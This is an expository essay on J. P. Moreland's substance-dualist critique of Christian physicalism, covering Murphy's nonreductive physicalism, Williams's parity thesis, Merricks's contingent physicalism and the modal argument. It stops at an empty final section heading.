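# J. P. Moreland's critique of Christian physicalism: Nancey Murphy, Kevin Corcoran and the parity thesis

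## What Moreland and Christian physicalists say a human person is

Christian physicalism is the view that God is immaterial but human persons are wholly physical and have no soul. It has been a minority position in the history of Christianity. The dualist philosophers Goetz and Taliaferro write that for two thousand years most Christians have believed in a soul that outlives the body and regains a body at the final resurrection. Kevin Corcoran, a Christian physicalist, grants that most if not all orthodox theologians of the early church were dualists. In recent decades, though, a growing number of Christian philosophers have rejected the soul while still believing in an immaterial God and the resurrection.

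J. P. Moreland, a professor of philosophy at Biola University's Talbot School of Theology, is a persistent critic of Christian physicalism. He defends substance dualism, the view that a human person is or has an immaterial soul. Nancey Murphy of Fuller Theological Seminary holds nonreductive physicalism, the position he has attacked at greatest length. On this view, a person is a physical organism whose higher capacities are real and make a causal difference. Kevin Corcoran of Calvin College thinks that a body makes up a person without being identical to the person, as bronze makes up a statue. The philosopher Clifford Williams defends a more modest claim, the parity thesis, that Christian physicalism and Christian dualism are on an equal intellectual footing. Shlemon (2017) reported in *Debating Christian Physicalism* that Moreland, Murphy and Corcoran were among the three dualists and three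 physicalists who gave papers at a meeting of the Evangelical Philosophical Society in November 2017.

Much Christian teaching depends on who is right. Moreland (2023), in *The Modal Argument and a Rejoinder to Contingent Physicalism*, lists the afterlife, the disembodied "intermediate state" between death and resurrection, and what it means for God to have made human beings in his image. The dispute also affects medical ethics. Moreland (1995), in *Humanness, Personhood, and The Right to Die*, disagreed with the Christian ethicist Robert Wennberg, who held that a permanently unconscious patient is still a living human but no longer a person, so doctors may allow biological death to occur. Moreland answers that being a person is related to being human as being coloured is related to being red. Everything red is coloured, though not everything coloured is red. In the same way, every human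 is a person, though some persons, such as angels, may not be human.

In *The Soul, ID Research, and a Science-Engaged Theology*, Moreland therefore dates the person from conception and prefers to judge death by the loss of the whole organism's biological functioning rather than by brain death. He concedes that dualists disagree about brain death, which gives some support to Corcoran's 2003 argument that belief in a soul does not commit anyone to one particular ethical stance.

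### The soul, and two kinds of whole

Moreland defines substance dualism as the view that there is a wholly immaterial soul (or self, or ego), that it is not identical to its physical body, and that it grounds personal identity, meaning that it makes the person the same individual over time. He calls this "generic" substance dualism because dualists who agree on little else can accept it. The definition covers both Descartes, who tied the mind to the body by cause and effect alone, and dualists who think that the brain generates the soul.

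The second clause relies on a strict notion of identity. If x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y, so one thing true of the soul but not of the body would be enough to show that they are distinct. Even a perfect correlation does not establish identity. Moreland points out that every figure with three sides has three angles, yet having three sides is a different property from having three angles. The third clause matters most in his dispute with other Christians because it concerns what would make someone who rises on the last day the same individual who died. He argues from a theory of parts and wholes that no body could do this.

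A separable part, such as a table leg, can exist apart from the whole it belongs to. An inseparable part depends on its whole for its existence. Moreland's example is the roundness of a particular ball. Other balls may be round, but this instance of roundness ceases to exist when the ball does. He calls such a dependent feature a mode. A particular pain is likewise a mode of whoever feels it, and no pain exists without someone to feel it.

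An aggregate is a whole made of separable parts that stand in external relations. These are relations, such as *being on top of*, that things can enter and leave without changing in themselves. A table is an aggregate. Its legs existed before it did, and a carpenter imposed their arrangement from outside. Moreland adds that an aggregate has its parts essentially (mereological essentialism), so replacing a table's leg produces, strictly speaking, a different table.

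A substance, in his usage, meets four conditions:

- it has properties, but nothing more basic has it;
- it remains literally the same thing while its accidental properties change;
- it may have modes but has no separable parts;
- it is "complete in species", a full member of a kind. A human being is; a hand is not, because one still has to ask whether it is a human's or a gorilla's.

Living organisms are the standard examples. A heart chamber is what it is because of its role in the heart, the heart because of its role in the circulatory system, and the circulatory system because of its role in the organism, so the parts depend on the whole for what they are. A car door is still a car door after it is removed from the car, but Moreland agrees with Aristotle that a severed hand is no longer strictly a human hand.

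Living things take in and shed atoms, which look like separable parts. Moreland answers this difficulty by saying that an atom changes in kind when a body absorbs it. On his view, the atom keeps its chemical behaviour, takes its identity from the organism while it is there, and recovers its old nature if it leaves intact. No laboratory test could distinguish this account from the ordinary one, in which the atom stays an atom throughout, so the distinction between substance and aggregate has to be defended by philosophical argument.

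Moreland's argument here is about persistence. He holds that, if physicalism is true, an organism is just a very complicated aggregate. Cells die and others replace them, so the aggregate of ten years ago no longer exists, but the person of ten years ago does. Mind Matters' *J.P. Moreland*, a summary of a 2025 conversation with him, gives the same reasoning in popular form, with a woodpile as the aggregate. Christian physicalists can accept that persons persist and deny that a wholly physical organism must be an aggregate that stops existing when its parts are replaced. This is where the two sides disagree, and Moreland's own examples do not settle it. His introductory article on physicalism and dualism lists a carbon atom among the substances, along with a dog and an angel, while his paper on the soul and science puts atoms with chairs among the aggregates. If a carbon atom can be a substance,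 some wholly physical things are substances, and the physicalist may ask why an organism could not be one too.

### An Aristotelian soul, and Van Dyke's objection

Moreland's own dualism goes well beyond the three clauses. Following Aristotle and his medieval readers, he takes the soul to be the form of the body, which makes a quantity of matter into a living human organism and keeps it alive as one. In his view, the mind is only one of the soul's faculties. The soul also contains the capacities for growing and animating a body, and it is present as a whole in every part of that body. A body without its soul is a corpse, which he regards as an aggregate rather than an organism.

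He distinguishes two versions of this view. In the first, the soul explains a living thing's unity and endurance, and biology explains the mechanisms. In the second, which he calls organicism, the soul is also the first cause of the body's development and the plan for it, and DNA is material that the soul uses. Moreland admits that some of the second version's scientific theses are out of favour, though he thinks they are coming back. His case against Christian physicalism needs only the first version, so doubting that genes are mere instruments of a soul is no reason to dismiss that case.

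In a 2000 book, Moreland and the ethicist Scott Rae named their position "Thomistic substance dualism", after Thomas Aquinas. Van Dyke (2009), in *Not Properly a Person*, objects that Aquinas denied both of its central claims, that the rational soul is a substance and that this substance is the human person. Aquinas held that an individual substance in the full sense must be able to exist on its own and be complete in species. In his view the soul meets the first condition, since it survives death, but not the second, since it is only part of what it takes to be a human being. Aquinas therefore wrote "I am not my soul" in his commentary on First Corinthians.

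Moreland and Rae had said that they followed Aquinas in spirit but not in every detail, so the historical complaint alone might only require them to give up a label. Van Dyke's philosophical complaint is harder to dismiss. Suppose that David has blue eyes. If David is his soul, an immaterial thing must somehow have that blueness. It also follows that either his body is no part of him, or it is part of something immaterial. She considers the second option a serious drawback to accept for the sake of a unified account of human nature.

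In his more recent paper, Moreland writes that the body is a mode of the soul, so the soul could exist without the body but not the reverse. He also still requires a substance to be complete in its species, the condition on which Aquinas denied that the soul is a substance. Moreland can keep this condition only because he identifies each living organism with its soul. His position is consistent, but it implies that a person could lack a body altogether and still be a complete human being. This is an odd result for a theory that Van Dyke reads as an attempt to bring soul and body closer together than Descartes did.

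Moreland and Rae give a theological argument for identifying a human person with a soul. They argue that God and the angels are the clearest cases of persons, that they are immaterial, and that other things count as persons by resembling them. But the relevant resemblance could be rationality rather than immateriality. Aquinas accepted the same ancient definition of a person, "an individual substance with a rational nature", and applied it to God and angels, but he still held that flesh and bones belong to what "human person" means.

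### The unity of consciousness

Moreland also argues from what experience is like at a single moment. Closer to Truth's *Moreland's Christian Soul* gives the core of the argument, which concerns the visual field, everything a person sees at once. Spelled out in steps, the argument is:

1. Someone who looks around a room has one awareness of the whole scene.
2. If physicalism is true, the subject of that awareness is a brain or a body, and a brain or a body is an aggregate of separable parts.
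3. An aggregate can be aware of the scene only through its parts, each of which registers a piece of it (a certain wavelength of light, say) and none of which registers all of it.
4. Many awarenesses of pieces do not amount to one awareness of the whole.
5. So the subject is not a brain or a body.
6. So the subject is, or contains, something that has no separable parts, and this is the soul.

Step 4 is the argument's central intuition. Mind Matters (2025) reports a relevant analogy from Moreland's criticism of panpsychism, the view that bits of matter are themselves conscious. If each spectator in a football crowd watches something different, they are all aware of something, but no one sees the whole ground. A physicalist might suggest that some region of the brain collects all the pieces. But that region also has parts, so we can ask again what is aware of the whole.

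Tim Bayne, a philosopher of mind who has debated the argument with Moreland in print, accepts a stronger claim than step 1. According to Mendelovici (2011), in *Review of Tim Bayne’s The Unity of Consciousness*, his 2010 book defends the thesis that a subject's experiences are necessarily unified. Yet he takes these subjects to be human animals, which have parts. This challenges step 3. On Bayne's account, seeing the lamp and hearing the rain belong together because both are parts of one total experience, which the animal has. The account doesn't require each bit of brain to have a small experience of its own, so there are no separate subjects to combine, and Bayne can accept step 4 without giving up his view.

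One numbered version of the argument, in the blog post *unity of consciousness* (2005), states the assumption behind step 3 explicitly. It says that the body is nothing more than an organized collection of parts, or "in other words, holism is false". The argument should trouble anyone who already believes that about physical things. Anyone who thinks an organism as a whole can have capacities that its parts lack, as Murphy does, will want the assumption defended first. Moreland's theory of aggregates is meant to defend it, so the visual-field argument depends more on his metaphysics than it seems to. Bayne's reply, however, describes what the unity of an experience consists in but leaves open how billions of separate neurons give rise to a single total experience.

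Even if the argument were sound, it would not establish Moreland's Aristotelian soul. William Hasker, who uses much the same argument, thinks that the brain produces the soul, and the 2005 version allows for a soul that is spread out in space.

Dualists sometimes support the argument with introspection. Goetz and Taliaferro distinguish a weak claim, that people who introspect are not aware of any part of themselves doing the thinking, from a strong claim, that they are aware of having no parts. Only the strong claim would show that the self is simple. Moreland endorses the strong claim but concedes that "an absence of awareness is not an awareness of absence". Peter van Inwagen, a Christian physicalist, reports that he finds a living animal when he introspects.

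### Why some Christians give up the soul

The most familiar reason for Christian physicalism is that the mind depends so closely on the brain. *Christian Physicalism and Personal Identity*, published by Metanexus, quotes Murphy as finding it "not necessary to postulate a second metaphysical entity, the soul or mind" to explain what human beings can do. O'Connor (2013), in *Christian Theology, Science, and the Human Soul*, says that substance dualism fits the findings of neuroscience poorly. Van Inwagen responds to the dualist Richard Swinburne, who had asked readers to imagine gradually separating from their bodies, beginning with alcohol no longer affecting them. Van Inwagen replies that he cannot imagine alcohol having its usual effect on his brain without affecting his sobriety, and he doubts that anyone who claims to have imagined this has thought it through.

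Moreland holds that the soul, while it is in a body, needs a working brain to exercise its powers. He therefore expects neuroscientists to find correlations between mental states and brain states everywhere, but these would not show that the two are identical. Physicalists can still argue from economy that if neuroscience explains mental life, there is no reason to add a soul, but that argument is only as strong as the explanations. Jones and LaRock (2021), in *From Murphy’s Christian Physicalism to Lowe’s Dualism*, reply that Murphy has not shown how neuroscience explains the felt quality of experience, or its unity and privacy.

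The Christian physicalist Lynne Rudder Baker repeats an older objection that nobody understands how an immaterial thing could move a material one. This is awkward for a Christian to press because, as Goetz and Taliaferro observe, everyone in this debate believes that an immaterial God acts on the world. Baker raises a better question when she asks what makes it true, if souls can exist without bodies, that there is one soul with some thoughts and not two souls with half as many each. Goetz and Taliaferro answer that nothing further makes it true, and that the same goes for bodies, each of which simply is the individual it is.

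Moreland rejects the charge that dualism is a Greek import, foreign to the Bible's Hebrew view of the human being as a unity. In *Do Humans Have Souls?*, Murphy (2013) claims only that Scripture does not rule physicalism out and that physicalism may be closer to biblical thinking than dualism is. On the dualist side, Goetz and Taliaferro rely on the theologian John Cooper, who argues that the biblical writers assume a distinction between soul and body without theorizing about it. If both readings are fair to the texts, the question has to be settled on other grounds.

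The resurrection gives physicalists their most distinctively Christian argument. Rickabaugh (2017), a dualist, describes their charge as the claim that dualism trivializes bodily resurrection. Trenton Merricks asks why getting a body back would matter much if a believer's soul goes straight to God at death. If so, he argues, death would be better than quitting one's job for a beachfront villa in Hawaii, yet the New Testament calls death an enemy. For a physicalist, the dead can live again only by being resurrected. Van Inwagen adds that the horror of death lies in the thought that he himself, and not some vehicle of his, will one day be a corpse.

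Moreland replies that a soul without a body is in an incomplete and unnatural state, which resurrection puts right. This is a fair but limited answer, and it suits his Aristotelian soul, which is made to animate a body, better than it would suit a Cartesian mind. But Van Dyke's objection applies here too, because on Moreland's view the person still fully exists without a body, only in a deprived state. Aquinas thought that the human being stops existing at death and exists again only at resurrection, so he could accept most of what Merricks asks for and still keep the soul. The physicalist has no soul to preserve the person between death and resurrection, and so has to explain what makes the one who rises the same individual as the one who died, when the body may have rotted or burned in between.

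## The parity thesis: could God make matter think?

Clifford Williams thinks that neither Christian physicalists nor Christian dualists have an advantage over the other, and he bases his case on a suggestion by the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Locke wrote that we may never know whether a merely material thing can think. God might have given suitably arranged matter the power to think, or joined a thinking immaterial substance to it. Locke found the first option hardly more difficult to understand than the second, because nobody knows what thinking consists in. He added that our ignorance does not harm religion, since the God who made people conscious in this life can make them conscious again in another.

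Locke was not a physicalist. He held that matter could not be the eternal first thinker, and he denied only that anyone could be certain whether the human soul is immaterial. According to *Locke's Composition Principle and the Argument for God's Immateriality*, he based his claim about the first thinker on the principle that a thinking being cannot consist of unthinking parts, which also explains why he believed the soul is very probably immaterial. Moreland's argument from the unity of consciousness rests on a similar principle.

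### Williams's argument

Williams developed Locke's suggestion in *Christian materialism and the parity thesis* (1996). Moreland (1998), in *Locke's Parity Thesis about Thinking Matter*, sets out the argument in four steps, which run as follows when the premise that supports the rest comes first:

1. There is no contradiction in saying that matter thinks or that it does not, and none in saying that nonmatter thinks or that it does not.
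2. God is omnipotent, so he can make either matter or nonmatter think or not think.
3. The same goes for the mind's moral and religious activities, so God can give moral and religious characteristics to a purely material being or to an immaterial one.
4. So thinking matter is no more mysterious than thinking nonmatter.

(Moreland's summary has "non-thinking matter" at the end of the last step, evidently a slip, since Williams needs a comparison with nonmatter that thinks.)

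Williams supports step 1 with topic-neutral descriptions, meaning descriptions of matter or nonmatter that leave open whether it can think. Calling something "nonmatter" only says what it is not, so it might or might not think and feel. Williams concludes that immaterial souls explain less than dualists suppose. If something can be immaterial without thinking, then saying that part of a person is immaterial does not explain why that person thinks.

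Even if God could do both things, they might not be equally mysterious to us. Equal mystery would not be enough for the parity thesis either, because the evidence could still favour one of two equally mysterious hypotheses. But Locke's suggestion does threaten any dualist argument that starts from the claim that matter could not possibly think.

### Special nonmatter and special matter

Moreland replied in 1998 that dualists do not believe in the kind of soul Williams describes. In his view, a soul is a substance whose essence includes mental powers, not a piece of generic nonmatter that might or might not think. If so, whether nonmatter in general can think is irrelevant. But this explains little about why people think. Saying that they think because they have something whose nature is to think is somewhat like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it has the power to cause sleep.

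In *Topic neutrality and the mind–body problem* (2000), Williams answered that physicalists can likewise say that a brain is a special kind of matter whose essence is to think and feel, rather than generic matter. Neither side has an advantage if both use topic-neutral descriptions or if both appeal to essences.

*Topic neutrality and the parity thesis* (Moreland 2001) discusses two other arguments from Williams alongside this one. First, Williams objected that dualists reject topic-neutral descriptions because they treat the mind–body problem as a matter of analysing concepts. He preferred an empirical approach, which he thought favoured physicalism and in any case required a neutral starting point. Second, he argued that a topic-neutral description is still possible even if dualists insist on essences. If both sides believe in something that thinks by nature, that description leaves open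 whether the thing is material.

Moreland answered that Williams had not shown how observation could settle the matter. The reply is reasonable if, as Moreland holds, dualism and physicalism are empirically equivalent. It also helps Williams a little, because if no experiment can support dualism over physicalism, dualists need a philosophical argument for preferring their view.

### Moreland's replies of 2001

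One such argument concerns the move from "no contradiction" to "God can do it". Someone can say that water is not H2O without contradicting himself, and before modern chemistry a sensible person might have said so. Yet if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else. A claim can therefore be free of contradiction and still be impossible, and omnipotence is not normally taken to include the power to do the impossible. So step 2 of Williams's argument does not follow from step 1.

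This is a good objection to Williams's inference, but it does not show that thinking matter is impossible. Chemists discovered the fact about water that rules the alternative out, and Moreland needs a corresponding fact about matter. Alvin Plantinga, another Christian dualist, offers one in *Against Materialism*. He argues that a belief is always about something, such as the British losing the American Revolutionary War, and that no event in a nervous system could be about anything. If he is right, matter cannot have beliefs. But a follower of Locke could ask how an event in an immaterial substance could be about the British, and that may be no easier to explain.

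Moreland next replies that "thinking matter" may be only a new name for the soul. If Williams distinguishes ordinary matter, which does not think by nature, from special matter, which does, he has replaced the old dualism with a new one. Moreland has a point if the brain contains some extra ingredient unlike ordinary carbon and hydrogen. But Williams could say that the atoms are ordinary and that the living brain they compose thinks by nature. Moreland would object that such a brain is an aggregate, which brings back the disagreement about whether physical wholes can be substances.

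Moreland's objection to special matter is also awkward, given his own belief that atoms change in kind when a living body absorbs them.

Two more of his objections concern what he regards as strange consequences of topic neutrality. A neutral description might define pain as whatever state results from injury and leads to wincing. If a Vulcan, one of the aliens in *Star Trek*, had an experience of red with the same causes and effects as our pain, he would then count as being in pain. Moreland finds this absurd, since he thinks that how a state feels makes it a pain. He also objects that, on a neutral account, a mental state could have belonged to someone else. Dualists like him hold that each mental state is a mode of the particular person who has it, so one person's headache could not have been another's.

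These objections work against someone who is neutral about what pain *is*, but Williams's main claim is about what can *have* pain. He can agree that pain is essentially a feeling and still maintain that God could give that feeling to a brain. He can also agree that this headache could only have been Fred's, because that leaves open whether Fred is material.

### What would be left of the idea of a spirit

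Moreland's most developed objection is that if matter could think, the concept of a spirit would lose its content. If matter can think, feel and choose, then describing God as a being who does these things doesn't settle whether God is material. Orson Pratt, a nineteenth-century leader of the Latter-day Saints, believed in a physical God, and Moreland argues that Williams has no principled way to rule one out. Christian physicalists have other reasons for thinking that God is immaterial, though. For example, they believe that God created all matter, so he can hardly consist of it.

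Moreland (2013), in *A conceptualist argument for a spiritual substantial soul*, turns the objection into an argument that thinking matter is impossible. He claims that understanding what a kind of thing is requires a distinct positive concept of it, one that includes something specific to that kind. Someone who knows only that dogs are mammals lacks a distinct concept of a dog, because cats are mammals too. Moreland then argues that we understand what it is for God to be a spirit, so we must have a distinct positive concept of a spirit. "Immaterial" and "not extended in space" can't supply it, because they are negative and equally true of the number two. The only positive features left are the powers of consciousness. If matter could also have those, nothing positive would distinguish a spirit, and we would not understand what a spirit is. Moreland concludes that matter cannot think and,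 since we are either thinking matter or thinking spirits, that we are spirits.

A referee suggested that two kinds of thing could share some specific features and still be distinct. The example was the successive conceptions of the electron held by Thomson, Bohr and later quantum physicists. These conceptions overlap, but each includes some positive property that the others lack. Moreland's best answer is that a spirit would have no such property if matter could think.

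But the definition of a spirit in the same paper gives Locke a reply. Moreland defines a spirit as a substance that *essentially* has properties such as thoughts, beliefs and desires, or the potential for them. The matter Locke imagined thinks only because God has added that power, and it would still be matter without it. Having mental powers by nature would therefore still be a positive feature that sets spirits apart. The argument has more force against Williams's suggestion that brains think essentially. Even there, a physicalist can deny that we understand spirits as well as Moreland believes. The philosopher Colin McGinn, whom Moreland quotes, calls the idea of a mental substance "extremely weird", though a Christian would be uncomfortable saying the same about God.

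### Existing without a body

Moreland treats his own possibilities more generously than he treats Williams's. In his 2023 paper on the modal argument, Moreland defends a descendant of Descartes's case for the soul. "Modal" means that the argument concerns what is possible and what is necessary, and philosophers often express this by talking about possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been. In slightly simplified form, it goes:

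1. If x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of one is true of the other, and they could not have been two things. In symbols, (x = y) → □(x = y), where □ means "necessarily".
2. Wholly physical objects are essentially physical, and wholly spiritual substances are essentially immaterial.
3. Possibly, I exist and no physical objects exist.
4. My body is a physical object.
5. So possibly, I exist without my body.
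6. So I am not my body or any other physical object.
7. I am either a physical object or a spiritual substance.
8. So I am a spiritual substance.

For a long time critics concentrated on premise 3. Its defenders usually argue that we can conceive of existing without a body, but critics doubted that this shows we could exist without one. Moreland's example of water gives them another reason for doubt. There may be no contradiction in supposing that I exist without a body, but if I am an animal, and animals are essentially physical, then I cannot exist without one.

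It is fair to ask why the conceivability of thinking matter should count for less than the conceivability of disembodied life, because a physicalist can construct a parallel argument for the opposite conclusion. The physicalist replaces Moreland's premise 3 with "Possibly, I am a wholly physical thing that thinks." Premise 2 implies that if I am a spirit, I could not have been physical. But on the new premise I could have been, so I am not a spirit. Premise 7 then implies that I am a physical object. This argument is as valid as Moreland's, and the two conclusions cannot both be true. So anyone who accepts premises 2 and 7, and who can conceive both of existing without a body and of being wholly physical, has to say that one of these conceptions is misleading.

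Williams's claim is weaker than the new premise, because he says only that some matter could think, not that Moreland could have been matter. Moreland could accept that God might make some matter think and still deny that he himself could have been matter. This would be a safer position than the one he took in 2013, when he argued that thinking matter is impossible.

Moreland trusts the dualist intuition more because he thinks that people's awareness of themselves as simple also lets them recognize that they are distinct from their bodies. As evidence, he cites research suggesting that belief in souls appears across cultures and early in childhood, without religious teaching. The psychologist Paul Bloom calls us "natural Cartesians". Two historians of the soul, Raymond Martin and John Barresi, suggest that the belief may go back to the Neanderthals. Moreland thinks that direct awareness of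 the self best explains these findings.

The findings give dualists some justification for starting from their intuition. They are weaker evidence that the intuition is true, because children might think of minds and bodies separately just because they learn about them in different ways. The findings also don't show that thinking matter is inconceivable, since a child who easily imagines a ghost may imagine a talking teapot just as easily.

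### Merricks's contingent physicalism

In the 2023 paper Moreland sets premise 3 aside and defends premise 2, which used to be uncontroversial. The main critic of premise 2 is the Christian physicalist Trenton Merricks. In *A New Objection to A Priori Arguments for Dualism* (1994), Merricks imagines a dualist convincing a physicalist that she could exist in a world with no physical things. The dualist expects her to conclude that she is not her body. Merricks points out that she could equally conclude that her body is physical but could have existed without being physical. If this view, contingent physicalism, is true, the modal argument fails.

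So the physicalist has to give up either the belief that she is her body or the belief that her body is essentially physical. Merricks says that defenders of the modal argument have given no real argument for the second belief. Plantinga wrote that it seemed impossible to him that a material object could have been immaterial, and Saul Kripke called his own version of the premise evident. Merricks also denies that the premise follows from the definition of a body as a physical thing, and he gives a parallel example. Necessarily, the president of the United States is a member of the executive branch. It does not follow that Bill Clinton, who was president when Merricks was writing, is essentially a member of it, because Clinton might never have become president.

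Merricks thinks that the physicalist should keep the belief that she is her body and give up the belief that her body is essentially physical. She has arguments and evidence for the first belief, such as the correlations between mind and brain, but only an intuition for the second. Giving up physicalism would also force her to revise most of what she thinks about minds and persons. If she gives up the second belief instead, she has less to revise than one might expect, because she can still believe that bodies are physical wherever our laws of nature hold, that no body could ever *turn into* something immaterial, and that tables and rocks are essentially physical.

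In his central reply, Moreland distinguishes necessity *de dicto*, which belongs to a statement such as the one about presidents, from necessity *de re*, which belongs to a thing however we describe it. He agrees that the first does not imply the second, but he says that dualists never relied on the definition of "body". They mean that being physical is part of the nature of each wholly physical body. "President" stands for an office that someone can hold or not hold, whereas "wholly physical body" stands for a kind of thing. Following the philosopher Edmund Husserl, Moreland maintains that we grasp this directly when we are aware of our bodies, without inferring it.

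The distinction shows that the Clinton example does not refute premise 2, but it gives no new reason to believe the premise. Merricks never denied that the premise is initially very plausible. He asked whether a physicalist should keep it when it conflicts with something she believes on stronger grounds. Moreland replies that her grounds are weaker than she supposes, since many physicalists admit that it still seems to them that they are not their bodies. This answer is relevant, but its strength depends on how a particular physicalist judges the evidence from neuroscience.

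Moreland also accuses Merricks of inconsistency. Van Inwagen once proposed that God might secretly remove a person's body at death and leave a replica to be buried. Merricks objected that this may be possible but does not actually happen, and that we are concerned with the actual world. Moreland says that by the same standard Merricks should consider only worlds relevantly like ours, and in those worlds bodies are essentially physical. But if premise 2 covers only worlds like ours, premise 3 has to describe one of them, and a world with no physical objects is not much like ours. Moreland could repair this by imagining himself disembodied in a world that still has stars and trees. A physicalist might then ask whether our laws of nature allow it.

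Moreland's last challenge is to say what would make an immaterial thing in another possible world the same individual as this body. Merricks could answer that they are simply the same thing and nothing further makes them so. Moreland thinks this comes close to assuming what is in dispute. He also thinks identity can be basic in this way for something utterly simple, but not for a complex object like a body. The challenge is serious because a body and a spirit seem to have nothing in common that could make them one individual.

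The Incarnation raises a further difficulty for Christian physicalists. Goetz and Taliaferro, in *The Prospect of Christian Materialism*, argue that whatever is nonphysical is essentially nonphysical. On this view, God the Son could not have become a physical thing when he became human, so he must have taken on a body and acted through it, much as dualists think a soul does. A contingent physicalist has less reason to accept their premise, but if she holds that no body could turn into a spirit, she must explain why a spirit could turn into a body.

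Physicalists need not follow Merricks to resist the modal argument. Van Inwagen, who cannot imagine being disembodied, can reject premise 3 and keep the ordinary view that bodies are essentially physical. In *Persons and Bodies*, Corcoran (1998) examined several objections to Merricks's argument and found none persuasive, but still thought we should not accept it. He proposed an alternative both to dualism and to the view, which Merricks urged physicalists to keep, that a person is identical with her body.

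## Moreland's case against Nancey Murphy's nonreductive physicalism

Nancey Murphy defends physicalism mainly as a theory that science supports, so the modal argument matters less to her than it does to Merricks. In *Physicalism Without Reductionism*, Murphy (1999) distinguishes several claims that people often conflate. She accepts ontological reductionism, the claim that matter needs no extra ingredient, such as a vital force or a soul, to become a living or thinking thing. She rejects reductive materialism, which adds that only the smallest particles are "really real", and causal reductionism, the claim that the behaviour of the parts determines everything the whole does. Smith, one of her critics, describes her position in *Could We Know Reality, Given Physicalism?* as "nonreductive causally, yet reductive ontologically".

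Causal reductionism worries Murphy most. If our judgments were merely the outcome of physical laws, nobody would believe anything for a reason, and she thinks this would be devastating both to our ordinary view of ourselves and to theology. Yet physicalism seems to lead to causal reductionism. Suppose that every mental event goes with some brain event and that each brain event causes the next. The brain events then seem to do all the causing, and the mental events seem to be by-products with no effects of their own, which philosophers call epiphenomena.

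### The light in the window

Murphy's solution depends on supervenience, a relation in which higher-level properties depend on lower-level ones without being their effects. On the usual definition, two things cannot differ in their higher-level properties unless they also differ in their lower-level ones. Murphy adds circumstances to the definition, so that a property S supervenes on a property B if being B amounts to being S under circumstance c.

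Murphy gives the example of a light in her window. She and a friend agree that on Mondays the light means she is at home, and on other days it means she is out. The same electrical state therefore carries opposite messages on Monday and Tuesday. Nobody could work out the message from the wiring, because electrical terms can't describe days of the week.

Murphy thinks minds work similarly. In one experiment, people received a small electric shock on the back and felt either burning heat or icy cold, depending on what they expected. The expectation exists in the brain too, but many things could have produced it, such as the sight of an ice-cube tray or a remark from the experimenter. In her view, only the mental description, "expecting cold", picks out what these cases have in common.

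Murphy explains religious experience in the same way. A Christian who is ill may experience the illness as sharing in Christ's suffering, which requires only ordinary experience and certain beliefs, not a special faculty. A vision of Christ may involve the same brain processes as a hallucination and still be genuine if Christ caused it. This answers the worry that people without souls would have no means of contact with God. But a dualist could accept nearly all of this account, so it removes an objection to physicalism but gives no reason to accept it.

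### Three theories of empathy

In *A Critique of and Alternative to Nancey Murphy's Christian Physicalism* (2016), Moreland set out to criticize "the three central components" of Murphy's view and then to present a dualist alternative and its advantages. The abstract does not name the components. Moreland details his objections to her use of science and to her account of mental causation in two other works, a 2023 paper and a 2013 talk.

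In the paper, Moreland (2023), in *On the alleged explanatory impotence/conceptual vacuity of substance dualism*, responds to Murphy's claim that scientists are now fruitfully studying as brain processes all the capacities once credited to the soul. He asks us to assume that people have mirror neurons, and that someone whose mirror neurons are damaged cannot feel empathy. At least three theories fit this finding:

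- the feeling of empathy is identical to the firing of the neurons (strict physicalism);
- the feeling is a nonphysical state of the brain, which depends on the firing (property dualism);
- the feeling is a nonphysical state of a soul, which depends on the firing while the soul is in a body (substance dualism).

Each theory predicts that the damage will remove the empathy, so the theories are empirically equivalent and no experiment of this kind can decide between them. *Through Mirror Neuron Darkly*, from Biola's Center for Christian Thought, cautions that mirror neurons cannot explain empathy by themselves, but Moreland's argument would work with any other correlation between mind and brain.

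Some neuroscientists have held a similar view. Moreland points out that the Nobel laureates John Eccles, Roger Sperry and Francis Crick knew the same data, yet each held a different one of the three theories. Closer to Truth's *Owen's Mind-Body Powers* quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who writes that he and Crick chose the term "neural correlates" because it was neutral between dualism and physicalism. According to Mind Matters' *The Soul and Human Dignity* (2025), Moreland once presented the three theories to more than 100 neuroscientists at the National Institutes of Health, and none disputed that neuroscience alone cannot establish which theory is correct. Koch's remark is better evidence, because an audience may keep quiet for many reasons.

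In *Has Neuroscience Undermined Warrant For Believing In The Soul?*, Moreland compares a person to a driver locked in a car. If the steering wheel is broken, the driver may only be able to turn right, but he is still distinct from the car. We know that drivers are distinct from cars because we see them get out, but the comparison doesn't show that a person is likewise distinct from the body.

Murphy agrees that no amount of evidence could refute dualism. Moreland still rejects Williams's parity thesis, because he thinks dualism and physicalism are equal only as far as experiments go. He holds that many dualists believe in the soul because they are directly aware of it, and that this belief is "properly basic", meaning that experience can justify it without support from other beliefs. When dualists do use the soul as an explanation, he says, they usually use it to explain philosophical facts,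 such as the unity of consciousness or our ability to act freely.

He also lists simplicity as one of the considerations that can break the tie. This is risky for a dualist, because physicalists argue that their view is simpler. The 2023 paper leaves simplicity aside as beyond its scope. If the three theories explain the data equally well, physicalism is ahead until the appeal to self-awareness or one of the philosophical arguments succeeds.

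### Inferring a mind from what a body does

In his paper on the soul and science, Moreland argues that we can infer mental causes from empirical data, a claim that may seem to conflict with what he says about empathy. One of his arguments comes from Swinburne. Someone stuck with a pin feels pain and then grimaces and rubs the spot. When she sees another person get stuck with a pin and react the same way, she can reasonably infer that he felt pain in between.

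The other argument comes from the philosopher E. J. Lowe. Suppose all the balls on a snooker table end up in the pockets, and a chain of physical causes fully explains the path of each ball. Lowe says that without a player's intention, it would still be an enormous coincidence that they all went in. The intention explains why an event of that kind happened.

Both arguments are compatible with empirical equivalence, because they support the existence of pains and intentions but do not establish what these are. Murphy also believes in pains and intentions, and denies only that they belong to a soul.

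Another of Moreland's examples is harder to reconcile with the equivalence claim. In 2011 Jeffrey Schwartz and Rebecca Gladding published a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder that, in Moreland's account, assumed a substantial self with free will. A patient with an overwhelming urge to wash his hands would pause, freely choose to think certain other thoughts, and keep this up for a few weeks. Scans before and after showed significant healing in the brain regions associated with the disorder. Moreland counts this as a successful prediction based on substance dualism.

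But a physicalist can say that thinking is brain activity and that repeated brain activity changes the brain. Murphy would expect the treatment to work, since she holds that our thinking modifies our neurons. The scans fit all three theories, by the same reasoning Moreland applies to empathy. The case does show that belief in a soul can lead a researcher to a useful idea, which partly answers the charge that dualism is scientifically unproductive.

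### Can a whole redirect its parts?

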